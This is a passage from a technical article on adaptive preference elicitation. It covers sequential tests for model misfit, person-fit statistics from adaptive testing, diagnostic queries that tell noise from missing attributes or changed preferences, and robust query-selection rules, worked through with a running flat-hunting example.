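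When the model and the rival both predict 0.5, the factor is 1 and W doesn't change. This seriously limits the test in practice because EIG favours questions whose answers the model can't predict. In a session of 20 questions, the two predictions may differ much on only four.

The time to an alarm also varies a lot. In the case of 0.9 against 0.7, W reaches 20 within ten answers 28% of the time and within 20 answers 62% of the time. A single test after the twentieth answer would detect the error more often:

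| Rule for a 20-answer session | False alarms | Error detected by answer 10 | Error detected by answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count misses once, at the end | 4.3% | Not possible | 76% |
| Alarm when W reaches 20 | 2.1% | 28% | 62% |
| Alarm when W reaches 9.5 | 4.9% | 43% | 70% |

The third rule uses the session's fixed length. A threshold of 20 is stricter than necessary for 20 answers, partly because it also accounts for later alarms. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives an exact version of the inequality for a finite number of observations, which allows a lower threshold. The system can still stop early, but the false-alarm rate may exceed 5% if it keeps checking after the planned end. The value 9.5 applies only to this example and would have to be recalculated for other predictions.

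Even the lower threshold does not recover all the lost power. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) criticises tests based on likelihood ratios, including W, for this loss when the maximum sample size is fixed. It proposes tracking whether the test planned for the final observation will reject. This is promising for preference surveys, which usually have a fixed maximum length. But the designer can use W without knowing how long the session will last.

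### Choosing a rival

A rival with a higher lapse rate is the safest choice. If λ is 0.1, the rival's probability for each answer is 0.9 times the model's plus 0.05. An answer that was likely under the model then lowers W by at most 5%, while an answer to which the model gave a probability of only 2% multiplies W by 3.4. This rival helps detect confident mispredictions by the model, but W barely changes when the model gives both options similar probabilities.

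A recalibrated rival, like the one in the table of probes, makes all the model's predictions more or less confident by the same rule. It is suited to detecting a wrong β. It can also estimate the size of the correction from earlier answers, as long as each prediction is set before its answer arrives.

A richer value model is better when the designer suspects a particular omission. Suppose the flat-hunter's assistant compares its model with one in which quiet is worth 0, 1 or 2 units, each with a probability of one third. It offers her the quiet flat against the one that is €100 cheaper and ten minutes closer. Under the assistant's own model, the probability that she picks the quiet flat is 0.12 each time. Under the richer model, it is 0.5 at first, so if she picks the quiet flat, W rises to 4.2. Updating the richer model on that answer raises its probability to 0.69, and if she picks the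 quiet flat again, W rises to 24. Two such answers would be enough for an alarm, and she has a 48% chance of giving both.

This speed depends on having the right rival model and the right question. *A CUSUM to detect person misfit* (Tendeiro and Meijer, 2012) likewise notes that likelihood-ratio tests for cheating and random guessing in exams are optimal only to the extent that the models of normal and abnormal behaviour are accurate.

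A designer who can't decide between rivals can use several and average their products. The average of fair bets is still fair, so the 5% limit holds. With three rivals, if two of the products are near zero, the third has to reach about 60 for the average to reach 20. At a growth rate of 0.154, that takes about seven more answers than reaching 20. Running three separate tests at 5% each and reacting to the first alarm would allow a false-alarm rate of up to 15%.

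### What an alarm means

An alarm may mean that the response model is wrong, but the fault may also lie in the prior or in an approximation that the system uses to update its beliefs. Nor does an alarm show that the rival model is right, since a rival that assumes too many lapses can still predict the answers better than a model that leaves out quiet.

A wrong prior can raise W only so far. Suppose the assistant gives the flat-hunter's true θ a prior probability of 0.005 and gives no other value a smaller one, while the rival uses the same response model but gives each of the five values 0.2. As she answers, W will approach 0.2/0.005, or 40, which is enough for an alarm even though the response model is correct. But W can't go above 40, because both models eventually learn the same θ and make the same predictions. If the assistant had given every value at least 0.01, this rival could never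 have taken W above 20. When the response model is wrong, W has no such limit, provided that the rival keeps predicting better and the system keeps asking questions on which the two models' predictions differ.

The system can remove the prior from the test by dividing the rival's probability for the whole sequence of answers by the highest probability that any single θ gives that sequence. The result is an e-process, a quantity that stays at or below a test martingale under every θ. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that Ville's inequality extends to e-processes, so an alarm is evidence against the whole hypothesis space. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) concludes that the best tests of this kind all use martingales in some way.

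This stricter test is less sensitive on trade-off questions. When the flat-hunter first chose flat B, the model's predictive probability was 0.5, but θ = 0.1 gave her choice a probability of 0.96. Dividing by 0.96 instead of 0.5 almost halves the first factor. When the question compares the quiet flat with the cheaper, closer one, every θ gives the same probability, so the stricter test loses no sensitivity. It is therefore a good choice for detecting a missing attribute if the session includes questions like that one.

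### Person-fit statistics in adaptive testing

Educational testers were working on a similar problem before the recent interest in e-processes. A computerised adaptive test estimates a person's ability after each question and picks the next question to match that estimate. If the answers don't fit the model, the person may have guessed, seen some of the questions before or run out of time.

The best-known person-fit statistic is the standardised log-likelihood, l_z. Let l be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the person's answers. Then

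l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

with both expectations calculated under the model. A large negative value means that the answers were less likely than they should have been. For questions with two possible answers, the numerator is the sum of wᵢ(cᵢ − pᵢ), where wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)). This is the same weighting that log loss gives to random probes.

l_z works poorly when questions match a person's ability because the weights are then close to zero. Bergstrom (1990), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, notes that a well-targeted test-taker should get about 50% of the questions right. At exactly 50%, every weight is zero and l_z is zero divided by zero. At 55% the weight is 0.2, compared with 2.2 at 90%. A strong student missing an easy question is a clear sign that something is wrong, but an adaptive test rarely asks her easy questions. Dünya (2024), in *Adapting the Person Fit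 Analysis*, attributes the low power of traditional statistics in adaptive tests to this narrow range of difficulty and to the tests being shorter.

The usual cut-offs are also unreliable. *Efficient corrections for standardized person fit statistics* explains that such statistics follow a standard normal distribution only if the true ability is known and the number of questions is infinite. Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer found that, in adaptive tests, l_z still departed from its theoretical distribution after it was corrected for the use of an estimated ability, and that its detection rates were similar to those of the uncorrected version in most cases. The correction is still under study, most recently in *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026).

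Cumulative-sum charts take a different approach. For each answer, the system calculates T, the difference between the actual and the expected score divided by the length of the test, and updates two sums:

C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + T)

C⁻ = min(0, previous C⁻ + T)

A run of unexpected correct answers raises C⁺, and a run of unexpected errors lowers C⁻. Neither sum can cross zero, so correct answers early in the test can't offset a later run of errors.

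Wan and Keller (2023), in *Using Cumulative Sum Control Chart to Detect Aberrant Responses in Educational Assessments*, give an example with a 40-question test. A test-taker with a 78% chance of answering the first question correctly does so, and C⁺ rises to 0.22/40, or about 0.006. To set the limits, they simulated 10,000 normal test-takers, recorded each one's most extreme value, and took the 2.5% and 97.5% points. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the limits were ±0.114, equivalent to about 4.6 more correct answers or errors than expected since the sum was last at zero. Because the limits come from the extremes of complete tests, they allow for checking after every answer, but only in a 40-question test.

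W has no such reset. Suppose the flat-hunter answers as the model predicts for ten questions and then becomes careless, so that her rate of expected choices falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Over those ten questions, a rival that predicts 0.7 typically loses about two thirds of its stake. W then needs about 27 more answers on average to reach the threshold of 20, compared with about 20 answers if the stake were intact. A cumulative sum of ln W that restarts at zero would avoid most of this delay. But the restarts restore the gambler's lost stake, so Ville's inequality no longer applies and the designer has to set the threshold by simulation.

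Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer point out that a chart can run during the test if it estimates ability from the earlier answers, but this estimate is less accurate than the final one, which is available only after the test. They also report that limits from industrial quality control assume normally distributed data, and single right-or-wrong answers do not follow a normal distribution. Groups of ten or more answers come close enough to one, but most preference sessions would provide only one or two such groups.

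*CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* found that cumulative sums had an advantage in detection, with false-alarm rates close to the intended ones unless the groups of questions were too small. An earlier report by van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer found that the detection rates of eight such statistics depended on the type of abnormal behaviour. A chart that detects a sudden loss of attention may therefore miss a person who consistently values something outside the model.

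Some evidence also comes from real people. Meijer (2001), in *Outlier detection in high-stakes certification testing*, analysed 1,392 examinees and could distinguish types of misfit. The closest case to preference elicitation is *Detection of aberrant item score patterns in a computerized personality test* (2010), in which 428 people took an adaptive personality test for career development. The researchers combined the charts with other personality measures and interviews, and found that similar trait scores could mean different things for different people. This suggests that a flag is most useful as a reason to ask the person more questions.

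Newer methods specify an alternative to the assumed response model. Dünya notes that cumulative sums work best when the parameters before and after a change are known, which they are not in adaptive testing. Sinharay (2016), in *Person Fit Analysis in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, therefore proposed three statistics that test for an abrupt change at an unknown point. *A Latent Variable Model with Change-Points* (2024) estimates the change-points together with people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions. Braeken and van Laar (2025), in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, criticise l_z because it compares people with a model fitted to data that include the misfitting people. They add a component for abnormal answering to the model, much like a rival model with more lapses.

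These statistics assume that the model is right and test whether the person fits it. *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* shows in simulations that when the model of the questions is wrong, false-alarm rates can be far too high for people at particular levels of ability. In preference elicitation, the same problem could cause these statistics to flag the flat-hunter as an abnormal respondent when the only thing wrong is the assistant's list of attributes.

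## Telling noise, missing attributes and changing preferences apart

When a person's answers keep contradicting the model's predictions, she may be answering carelessly, care about something the model leaves out, or have changed her mind during the session. All three can set off the same alarm, but each needs a different fix. If she is careless, the system should learn less from each answer. If the model is missing an attribute, learning less would only hide the omission. If her preferences have changed, the system should give her new answers more weight than her old ones.

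In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend treating a "failed" validity test in a health survey as an unexpected response that needs further inquiry. An adaptive system can inquire immediately by asking a question whose expected answer depends on what caused the response.

| Cause | Diagnostic query | Pattern it predicts |
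|---|---|---|
| Noise (low β) | The same question again | She changes her answer as often as the model expects, mostly on close calls |
| Lapses | One option better on every modelled attribute | Occasional misses on any pair, which she rarely repeats |
| Missing attribute | One option better on every modelled attribute | Misses that she repeats, only on pairs where the attribute differs |
| Position bias | The same pair with the sides swapped | She changes flat but stays on the same side |
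| Intransitive choice rule | Three options in pairs | The same cycle comes back |
| Context effects | An extra option that is clearly worse than one of the others | The option that beats it becomes more popular |
| Changed preferences | An early question asked twice late in the session | Late answers differ from the early one but agree with each other |
| Fatigue | An early question asked twice late in the session | Late answers often disagree with each other too |

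### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a model gives one of two flats a probability of 0.6 and attributes the uncertainty to independent noise, meaning a fresh random error each time the person sees the pair. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is then

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

If she actually gives the same answer on 95% of such pairs, her choices aren't random in the way the model assumes. She has a stable preference that the model can't represent and so treats as noise. An agreement rate of 95% means she has about a 97% chance of picking one particular flat in each pair, although the model can't predict which one. Repeating five questions is often enough to detect this. Under the model, she would give the same answer on all five only 4% of the time, compared with 77% if her true agreement rate is 95%.

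The 52% applies only if θ is known. If half the posterior predicts 0.95 and the other half predicts 0.25, the average is also 0.6, but the expected agreement is 77%, because her answers would be fairly consistent under either θ. The system should therefore calculate the expected agreement for each θ and average the results.

The flat-hunter is less consistent than the person in this example. Without knowing about quiet, the assistant estimated β at 0.39, which gives the cheaper, closer flat a 60% probability of being chosen and implies that she would agree with herself on 52% of repeats. She would actually agree with herself on 79% of repeats when both flats are on quiet streets and 57% when the cheaper one is on a busy road, or 68% overall. Distinguishing 68% from 52% takes about 58 repeats, with the same error rates as for the random probes.

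Repeating a question reveals more when the model predicts a tie but she has a clear preference. If two flats have the same rent and commute but only one is on a quiet street, the model predicts that she will give the same answer twice 50% of the time, whereas she would do so 89% of the time. The model often predicts a near tie on questions chosen by EIG, so a session has many questions suitable for repeating.

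High agreement shows that the model is missing something systematic, but not what it is. A habit of picking the flat on the left, or a wrong rule for combining the attributes, would also produce high agreement.

People may give the same answer twice because they remember the first one. If the flat-hunter recalls and repeats her earlier answer with probability m, and otherwise chooses afresh, the expected agreement rises from 0.52 to m + (1−m) × 0.52. She would have to repeat nine answers in ten from memory to reach 95% agreement, but only one in three to reach her actual 68%. Memory could therefore explain a moderate agreement rate but not a low one, because it can only make people look more consistent.

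The usual remedies are to space out the repeats and disguise them. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did both in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs among dozens of new ones, but they shuffled which side each patient appeared on and the order of the patients' features.

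An assistant with a single session can repeat a question ten questions later, with the sides swapped, the commute listed before the rent and €50 added to both rents. The model gives the altered pair the same probability because a weighted sum depends only on the differences between the options. However, someone with a firm limit of €1,200 might honestly answer differently if the extra €50 pushes one of the rents over that limit.

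### How consistent people are

Boerstler and colleagues analyzed responses from 52 people in the larger of their two studies. On the three repeated pairs where almost everyone agreed, people chose the patient they usually chose about 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 86 to 88% of the time, which corresponds to roughly 80% agreement between any two of a person's answers to the same pair. Only five people chose the same patient every time on all six pairs.

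Slips explain little of this instability. Participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of the repeated trials. There is also no evidence that they rushed. On one controversial pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. People's answers were also less stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar priority, as the logistic choice rule predicts. Boerstler and colleagues note that such people may be indifferent between the patients, in which case their answers can change even though their way of deciding is stable.

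Agreement rates elsewhere vary widely with the question. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer both times when asked whether they would have a test, but only 14 of 42 gave the same amount when asked what they would pay for it. *Experience and rationality under risk* reports 70.8% agreement on repeated choices very close to each person's point of indifference, and describes reversal rates of up to a third as common. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, where respondents could also reject both alternatives, agreement was only 57.9%.

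These figures, like scores on random probes, mean little until the system compares them with its model's predictions. For example, a 70% agreement rate would be suspiciously high if the model predicted a tie on every question, but suspiciously low if it gave one option a 95% probability each time.

### Slips and missing attributes

Someone who picks a flat that is worse on every modelled attribute may have made a mistake or wanted something the model leaves out. An estimate of λ can't distinguish between these explanations, but asking her again can.

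Suppose the flat-hunter picks the quiet flat over one that is €100 cheaper and ten minutes closer. If this was a lapse and λ is 0.1, she has only a 16% chance of picking it again. If she wanted the quiet, the chance is 69%. Picking it again multiplies the odds of a missing attribute, rather than a lapse, by about 4.4, and switching multiplies them by 0.37. The assistant can then show the same rents and commutes with both flats on quiet streets. Her chance of choosing the more expensive, more distant flat would stay at 16% if the first choice was a lapse, but would fall from 69% to 12% if she wanted the quiet.

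Health researchers often include a question with a dominated option, one that is worse on every attribute. Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, found such a test in 28 of 112 studies. In the 14 studies with data available, between 0% and 21% of participants chose the dominated option, and the only figure above 10% came from a study in which neither option was really dominant. Someone answering at random picks the worse of two options half the time, so a failure rate below 10% implies a lapse rate below 20%. Fewer people failed than the fitted choice model predicted in half of the questions analysed, and significantly more failed in only two.

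These results suggest that lapses are usually uncommon, at least among people who complete health surveys. Yet 46% of the studies with a dominance test excluded participants for failing it, either alone or in combination with other tests.

Tervonen and colleagues add that people may infer unlisted attributes from listed ones, such as better care from a higher price. The flat-hunter might suspect that something is wrong with a cheap flat near her office. She would then choose the more expensive one deliberately, and would do so again if asked, but a weight for quiet wouldn't explain her choice.

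In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas put repeated and dominated questions into four new surveys. They judged both unreliable for screening respondents and objected that including them uses up questions. In all but one scenario, these questions did considerably worse than the root likelihood, which needs no extra questions. The root likelihood is a score based on the probability the fitted model assigns to a person's answers.

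That is a good reason not to include diagnostic questions in every session. But Jonker and colleagues were testing whether the questions could identify bad respondents, and their benchmark was a fitted choice model, so the comparison doesn't show which test better detects an error in the model. A low root likelihood is also as ambiguous as low situational confidence, so it makes more sense to use a likelihood score to flag a possible problem and ask the diagnostic questions afterwards.

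### Position, cycles and extra options

Swapping the sides of a repeated pair tests for position bias, which would otherwise make the flat-hunter look consistent. If she changes her choice because of noise, she is equally likely to have picked the left side both times or the right side both times. If she changes her choice on six swapped pairs, noise alone would put all twelve picks on the same side only about 3% of the time.

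Comparing three options in pairs tests whether each option has a stable value. Suppose she takes the closer flat when the rents differ by less than €150, and otherwise takes the cheaper one. She compares flats at €1,000 and 60 minutes, €1,100 and 50 minutes, and €1,200 and 40 minutes. She prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, but the first to the third. Under the logistic rule, the probability of any particular cycle is at most 1 in 8, reached when all three flats are equally good. The probability of getting the same cycle twice is at most 1 in 64. These limits hold for any β and any missing attribute.

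Little is known about how often such cycles occur in practice. Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019), in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, gave health researchers a program that runs up to six validity tests on their survey data. Only three of the resulting summaries included a transitivity test, and none of the three showed a failure. The stability test had the highest failure rate.

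Adding an option reveals context effects, where the other options on offer change how a person chooses between two. Suppose the assistant adds a third flat to its first question, at €1,050 and 45 minutes, which is slightly worse in both respects than flat B at €1,000 and 40 minutes. The logistic rule, extended to three options, implies that the new flat takes choices from A and B in proportion to how often each was chosen. If B is instead chosen more often than before, neither noise nor a missing attribute can explain it. Measuring this requires many answers, from one person or pooled from several.

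*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the standard choice model with a cognitive model of these effects. The cognitive model assumes that people have stable preferences but perceive each option's value with some error. It also assumes that they compare the options attribute by attribute, again with some error, and combine both kinds of evidence. Under this model, people have a reason to think flat B is good because it easily beats the extra flat. The model's calculations are too slow for preference learning, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them.

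On four sets of human choices, their basic model reduced the log loss on held-out answers by between 1% and 6% compared with the standard model. On one set, about cars, an earlier model of context effects did best. The models differed much more in the preferences they inferred. In one dataset, people had judged which of two voting districts was more compact, and other participants had ranked whole sets of districts. The correlation between the inferred and actual rankings was 0.16 for the standard model and 0.62 for the cognitive model, although the cognitive model reduced log loss by only about 2%. A small error in predicted choices can therefore accompany a large error in inferred values. The test used only six sets of rankings, and the cognitive model needed prior assumptions about its parameters to do this well.

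De Peuter and colleagues also simulated adaptive sessions using the recorded choices of 75 people, picking each query by EIG. The cognitive model predicted the remaining choices significantly better than the standard model after each of the first 25 answers. However, the researchers who collected these choices had designed the questions to cover the full range of context effects, so the result doesn't show how often context effects matter in ordinary preference surveys.

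### Changed preferences and fatigue

Repeating an early question late in the session can show that something has changed, but the system has to ask it twice at that stage to find out what. The figures below are for the assistant's first question, with both flats on quiet streets and the flat-hunter starting at θ = 0.7 and β = 2.

| What happened during the session | Early and late answers agree | Two late answers agree |
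|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 72% |
| Her θ fell to 0.3 because she can work from home | 28% | 72% |
| She got tired and her β fell to 0.5 | 57% | 52% |

If preferences stay the same, independent noise can't bring the expected agreement below 50%, so a rate well below that is a strong sign of change. About eight repeated questions would be enough to detect a shift this large. Detecting the fatigue from early and late answers would take more than 50. Smaller changes of mind are harder to detect, and a change in how she weighs one attribute won't affect her answers to questions where both options have the same value of it.

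Preferences may be especially likely to change when the decision is unfamiliar. Keswani and colleagues cite psychological research in which people form their preferences as they make choices, so their first few answers don't reflect their later ones. In simulations, they changed a person's weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some simulated people began to use only one feature, some began to use all of them, and others switched to unrelated weights. With five features, Bayesian adaptive queries often regained their advantage over random ones within 20 questions. With ten features and a drastic change, adaptive queries did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, because they depended on answers that no longer applied.

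Boerstler and colleagues looked for such changes in real people by fitting a separate model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible kidney decisions, compared with 73% for models of different people. Models fitted to a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed on 89%. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

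The comparison doesn't establish this, because the simulated person never made a random error. Someone with stable preferences and ordinary noise would also produce session models that agree less than 89% of the time. The larger study allows a sharper test because it showed each repeated pair twice per session. Two answers to the same pair should agree equally often within and between sessions if people only answer noisily, but more often within a session if their preferences change between sessions.

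### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

All these diagnoses assume that some patterns in a person's choices express what she wants and others are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't justify that division, even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

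They split behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. A response model is a planner in this sense. Any reward function at all fits the behaviour if the planner is chosen to match. For example, three explanations always work:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these actions regardless.
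- She wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the worst action.

The logistic choice rule has the same problem. Its answer probabilities depend on β multiplied by the difference in value, so reversing the sign of both leaves them unchanged. A woman who likes short commutes and usually picks the flat she prefers is therefore indistinguishable, from her answers, from one who likes long commutes and usually picks the flat she likes less. Systems avoid this ambiguity by assuming that β is positive, but this assumption can't be confirmed from the answers.

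Favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three explanations above contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest, whereas a realistic explanation must also specify how strong each bias is. Simplicity also can't separate a person's values from their opposite, because reversing the signs of a realistic planner and reward barely changes the program's length.

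The results about simple explanations depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, supported mainly by how varied and detailed human judgements of rationality are. The basic ambiguity doesn't depend on those results or on the conjecture. An assistant that only forecasts which flat she will pick can ignore the ambiguity, because all the compatible explanations predict the same behaviour. But an assistant that recommends a flat has to decide which of her choices to take as a guide.

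Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards are better, or she may want Bob to win and think, from his confident play, that his are better. In practice, we could try to tell these opposite motives apart by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, which is much like asking a diagnostic query. But they point out that we would interpret this new behaviour using assumptions we already hold about people.

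The diagnostic queries rely on several such assumptions. Repeating a question separates noise from preference only if errors are independent and preferences don't change in between. Choosing a dominated option counts as a mistake only if everyone wants more of each listed attribute and considers nothing else. Swapping the sides assumes that nobody cares which side a flat appears on. Triples and extra options assume that a flat's value to her doesn't depend on what she compares it with. Repeating early questions later separates a real change of mind from tiredness only if a real change is coherent and lasts, while tiredness makes answers erratic.

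Together with a positive β, these assumptions rule out the three extreme explanations. They are consistent with the argument, whose conclusion is that some assumptions of this kind are necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set will be enough to infer the rest from data. Most people would probably accept that the side of the screen shouldn't matter, so treating position effects as errors is fairly safe. It is less clear how to treat a bias that affects every answer the same way.

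Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. Seeing an unusually high rent before the session could similarly make every rent look low to the flat-hunter and lead the assistant to overestimate how much she cares about commuting. Her answers would form no cycles and would stay the same when questions were repeated or the options swapped sides. The assistant could detect the influence by starting another session with a low rent, but it couldn't tell from the difference which session reflected her real preferences. Asking her wouldn't fully settle the question, since people's judgements of their own values can also depend on details such as question order.

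## Choosing the next question after a warning

A system that uses EIG will keep asking whatever best separates its current hypotheses unless its selection rule changes after an alarm, even though the alarm is a reason to doubt all of them. The better question depends on whether the system has several possible explanations, a known attribute that it models poorly, or no explanation.

### Questions that separate rival models

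EIG measures what an answer is expected to reveal about θ within one model. The same calculation can be applied to which model is right. Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues, in *Adaptive Design Optimization*, use it to tell apart competing models in cognitive science. The value of a query x is

I(x) = H[p(y|x)] − Σ p(m) · H[p(y|m,x)]

where p(m) is the current probability of model m, and p(y|m,x) is that model's prediction, averaged over its own parameters.

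Suppose two equally likely models give option A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The average prediction is 0.7, with an entropy of 0.881 bits. The two models' predictions have entropies of 0.469 and 1 bit, or 0.734 on average, so the question provides 0.147 bits about which model is right. If the person picks A, the odds of the first model are multiplied by 1.8, and if she picks B, they are divided by 5. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right model takes about eight such questions if it is the first model and about six if it is the second.

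The flat-hunter's assistant could compare its own model with the larger model from the sequential test, in which quiet is worth 0, 1 or 2 units with equal probability. In this example, all five values of θ are equally likely, and so are the two models.

| Question | EIG about θ (bits) | Information about which model is right (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Original trade-off, both flats on quiet streets | 0.44 | 0 |
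| Original trade-off, closer flat on a busy road | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Same rent and commute, one flat on a quiet street | 0 | 0.07 |
| Quiet flat against one that is €100 cheaper and ten minutes closer | 0 | 0.13 |

The ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking by EIG. The formula can also help choose diagnostic queries, with the possible causes as the rival models. For example, the flat-hunter picked the quiet flat over the cheaper, closer one. She has a 16% chance of picking it again if that was a lapse and a 69% chance if she wanted the quiet. If both causes are equally likely, repeating the question provides 0.22 bits of information about which one is right.

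Rival models of preference usually have different noise levels, which can make them harder to compare. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020), a method for telling apart six theories of risky choice, groups each theory with its noisy variants so that an occasional slip doesn't count as a separate theory. Cavagnaro, Gonzalez and colleagues (2013) work on the same problem in *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments*, and point out that experimenters can test only a handful of the possible choices, some of which are more diagnostic than others.

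Tests with people show how much data this can take. In *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung compared three formulas for how memory fades: a power curve, an exponential and a hyperbola. Participants studied six words, said distractor words aloud for between 1 and 40 seconds, and then tried to recall the six words. The system chose three delays for each participant and updated its estimates from the results before choosing delays for the next. In the first round it chose 1, 7 and 12 seconds, where the power curve predicted a much steeper decline than the other two formulas.

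They ran the experiment four times, with five participants each.

| Experiment | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Two of the four experiments strongly favoured the power curve. The other two were inconclusive, and the power curve came last in both. Each experiment recorded 810 words as recalled or forgotten. The three curves are unusually hard to tell apart, and a missing attribute can produce far larger differences in prediction. Even so, an assistant with 20 questions will probably be able to separate only explanations whose predictions differ greatly.

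The choice of prior matters more here than for learning θ. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, simulated experiments in which the prior didn't match the people taking part. Adaptive questions still estimated parameters better than other methods did, but when the aim was to choose between models, a mismatched prior could favour the wrong one, and adaptive questions made this worse.

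The flat-hunter example shows how this can happen. Suppose the designer expects anyone who cares about quiet to care a great deal. The larger model gives a 98% probability to quiet being worth 4 units and 2% to her true value of 1.4. She turns down the quiet flat 31% of the time. If she does so on the first question, the odds in favour of the model without quiet rise by a factor of about 100, because a refusal was very unlikely under the larger model. The same refusal raises the larger model's probability for 1.4 from 2% to 72%, but a system that stops comparing the models at this point has dropped the better one.

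### When every rival is wrong

The probabilities of the models add up to 1, so when one model loses probability, another gains it, even if none is right. Suppose the assistant considers only two models, its original one with β = 2 and the same model with β = 1. It repeatedly asks her to choose between the quiet flat and the cheaper, closer one. The first model gives the cheaper flat a probability of 88% and the second 73%, but she picks it only 31% of the time. After about six answers, the odds are typically 20 to 1 in favour of the noisier model. The assistant concludes that she is careless, although the noisier model predicts her choices worse than a coin toss would.

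A simple protection is to add a model that gives every answer a probability of one half. In this example, it would typically lead the noisier model by 20 to 1 after about ten answers. This model can't help recommend a flat, but its lead shows that the list of explanations is incomplete. The system should also compare the average surprise of the answers under the leading model with the average that model predicts. Here, the answers average 1.45 bits of surprise under the noisier model, which predicts 0.84.

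Neither protection works on questions that the system never asks. If all the rivals make the same prediction for a query, the answer can't show which one is right, so this rule avoids that query, just as EIG avoids queries for which every θ gives the same prediction. The system therefore still needs random probes.

### Selection rules that allow for a wrong model

A system that can't list the ways its model might be wrong can instead choose questions that should remain useful even if the model is wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats this choice as a game against an opponent. The experimenter picks a query, and the opponent picks the true process, which may differ from the model by no more than a fixed amount of Kullback-Leibler divergence. The experimenter wants the query that provides the most information in the worst case.

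The solution replaces EIG with a quantity known as Sibson's α-mutual information. For a finite set of hypotheses and answers it is

I_α(x) = α/(α−1) · log₂ Σ_y [ Σ_θ p(θ) · p(y|θ,x)^α ]^(1/α)

The parameter α measures trust in the model on a scale from 0 to 1. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes ordinary EIG. As it approaches 0, every query's value falls to zero, because an unlimited opponent can make any answer uninformative. For the assistant's first question, the value falls from 0.44 to 0.28 bits when α = 0.5.

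For α close to 1, the robust value is roughly the EIG minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the information gained. The rule therefore ranks a steady gain above a rare large one. Suppose one question almost perfectly separates a few hypotheses from the rest, and those few have a combined probability of 5%. Its EIG is 0.28 bits, but its answer will usually reveal little. A second question splits the hypotheses into two equally probable groups, one giving option A a probability of 79% and the other 21%. Its EIG is 0.26 bits, lower than the first question's, but at α = 0.5 it has the slightly higher robust value, 0.14 bits against 0.13.

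The rule was tested in 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems. One was a linear regression in which extreme errors were more common than the model assumed. The other was an A/B test, which splits subjects between two groups and estimates a success rate for each. Its results varied more than the model allowed. In both problems, the standard posterior was overconfident, and lower values of α improved calibration.

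In the regression, the error with the best design hardly changed, from 0.257 at α = 1 to 0.247 at α = 0.056. In the A/B test, the standard rule put 41 of the 100 subjects in the first group. At α = 0.147, the robust rule put none there, and the average error fell from 0.106 to 0.071. Leaving one group unmeasured can reduce the error if the prior is a better guide to that group than noisy data would be. But a preference system that did the same might stop asking about something it needs to know.

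These tests provide little evidence about a missing attribute. In both, the model was wrong only about the spread of results around the average, which is closer to a wrong noise setting than to structural misfit. The designer also must choose α before seeing any data, and the authors describe that choice as subjective.

When the system has to estimate I_α by simulation, searching for the highest value tends to find queries whose values the simulation has overestimated. The paper's remedy is to draw queries at random, giving higher probabilities to those with higher estimates, with a penalty for moving away from an initial distribution. In a ten-dimensional regression with 256 simulated outcomes per estimate, this reduced the average shortfall relative to the best design from 0.282 to 0.018. An assistant with five values of θ can calculate I_α exactly and doesn't need this remedy, but one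 that takes its probabilities from a language model might.

### Representative, informative and de-amplifying queries

Tang and colleagues start from how a wrong model affects predictions. They require a query to be informative about θ and representative of the decisions the system will have to predict. They also want it to be de-amplifying, meaning that it pulls the system's estimate back where the estimate's error adds to the error of the best-fitting hypothesis.

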